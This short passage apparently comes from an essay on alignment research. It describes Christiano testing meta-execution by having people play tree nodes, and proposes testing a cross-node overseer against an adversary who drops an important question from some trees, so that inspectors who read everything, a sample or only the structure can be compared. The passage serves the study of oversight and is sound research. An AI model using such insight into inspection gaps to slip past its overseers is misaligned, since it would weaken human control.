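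Christiano thought people could test many of these ideas by playing the nodes themselves. He spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution and came away more optimistic about it. To test a cross-node overseer, researchers would also need an adversary. They could remove an important question from some trees but not others, then compare inspectors who read everything, those who read a sample and those who see only the structure.
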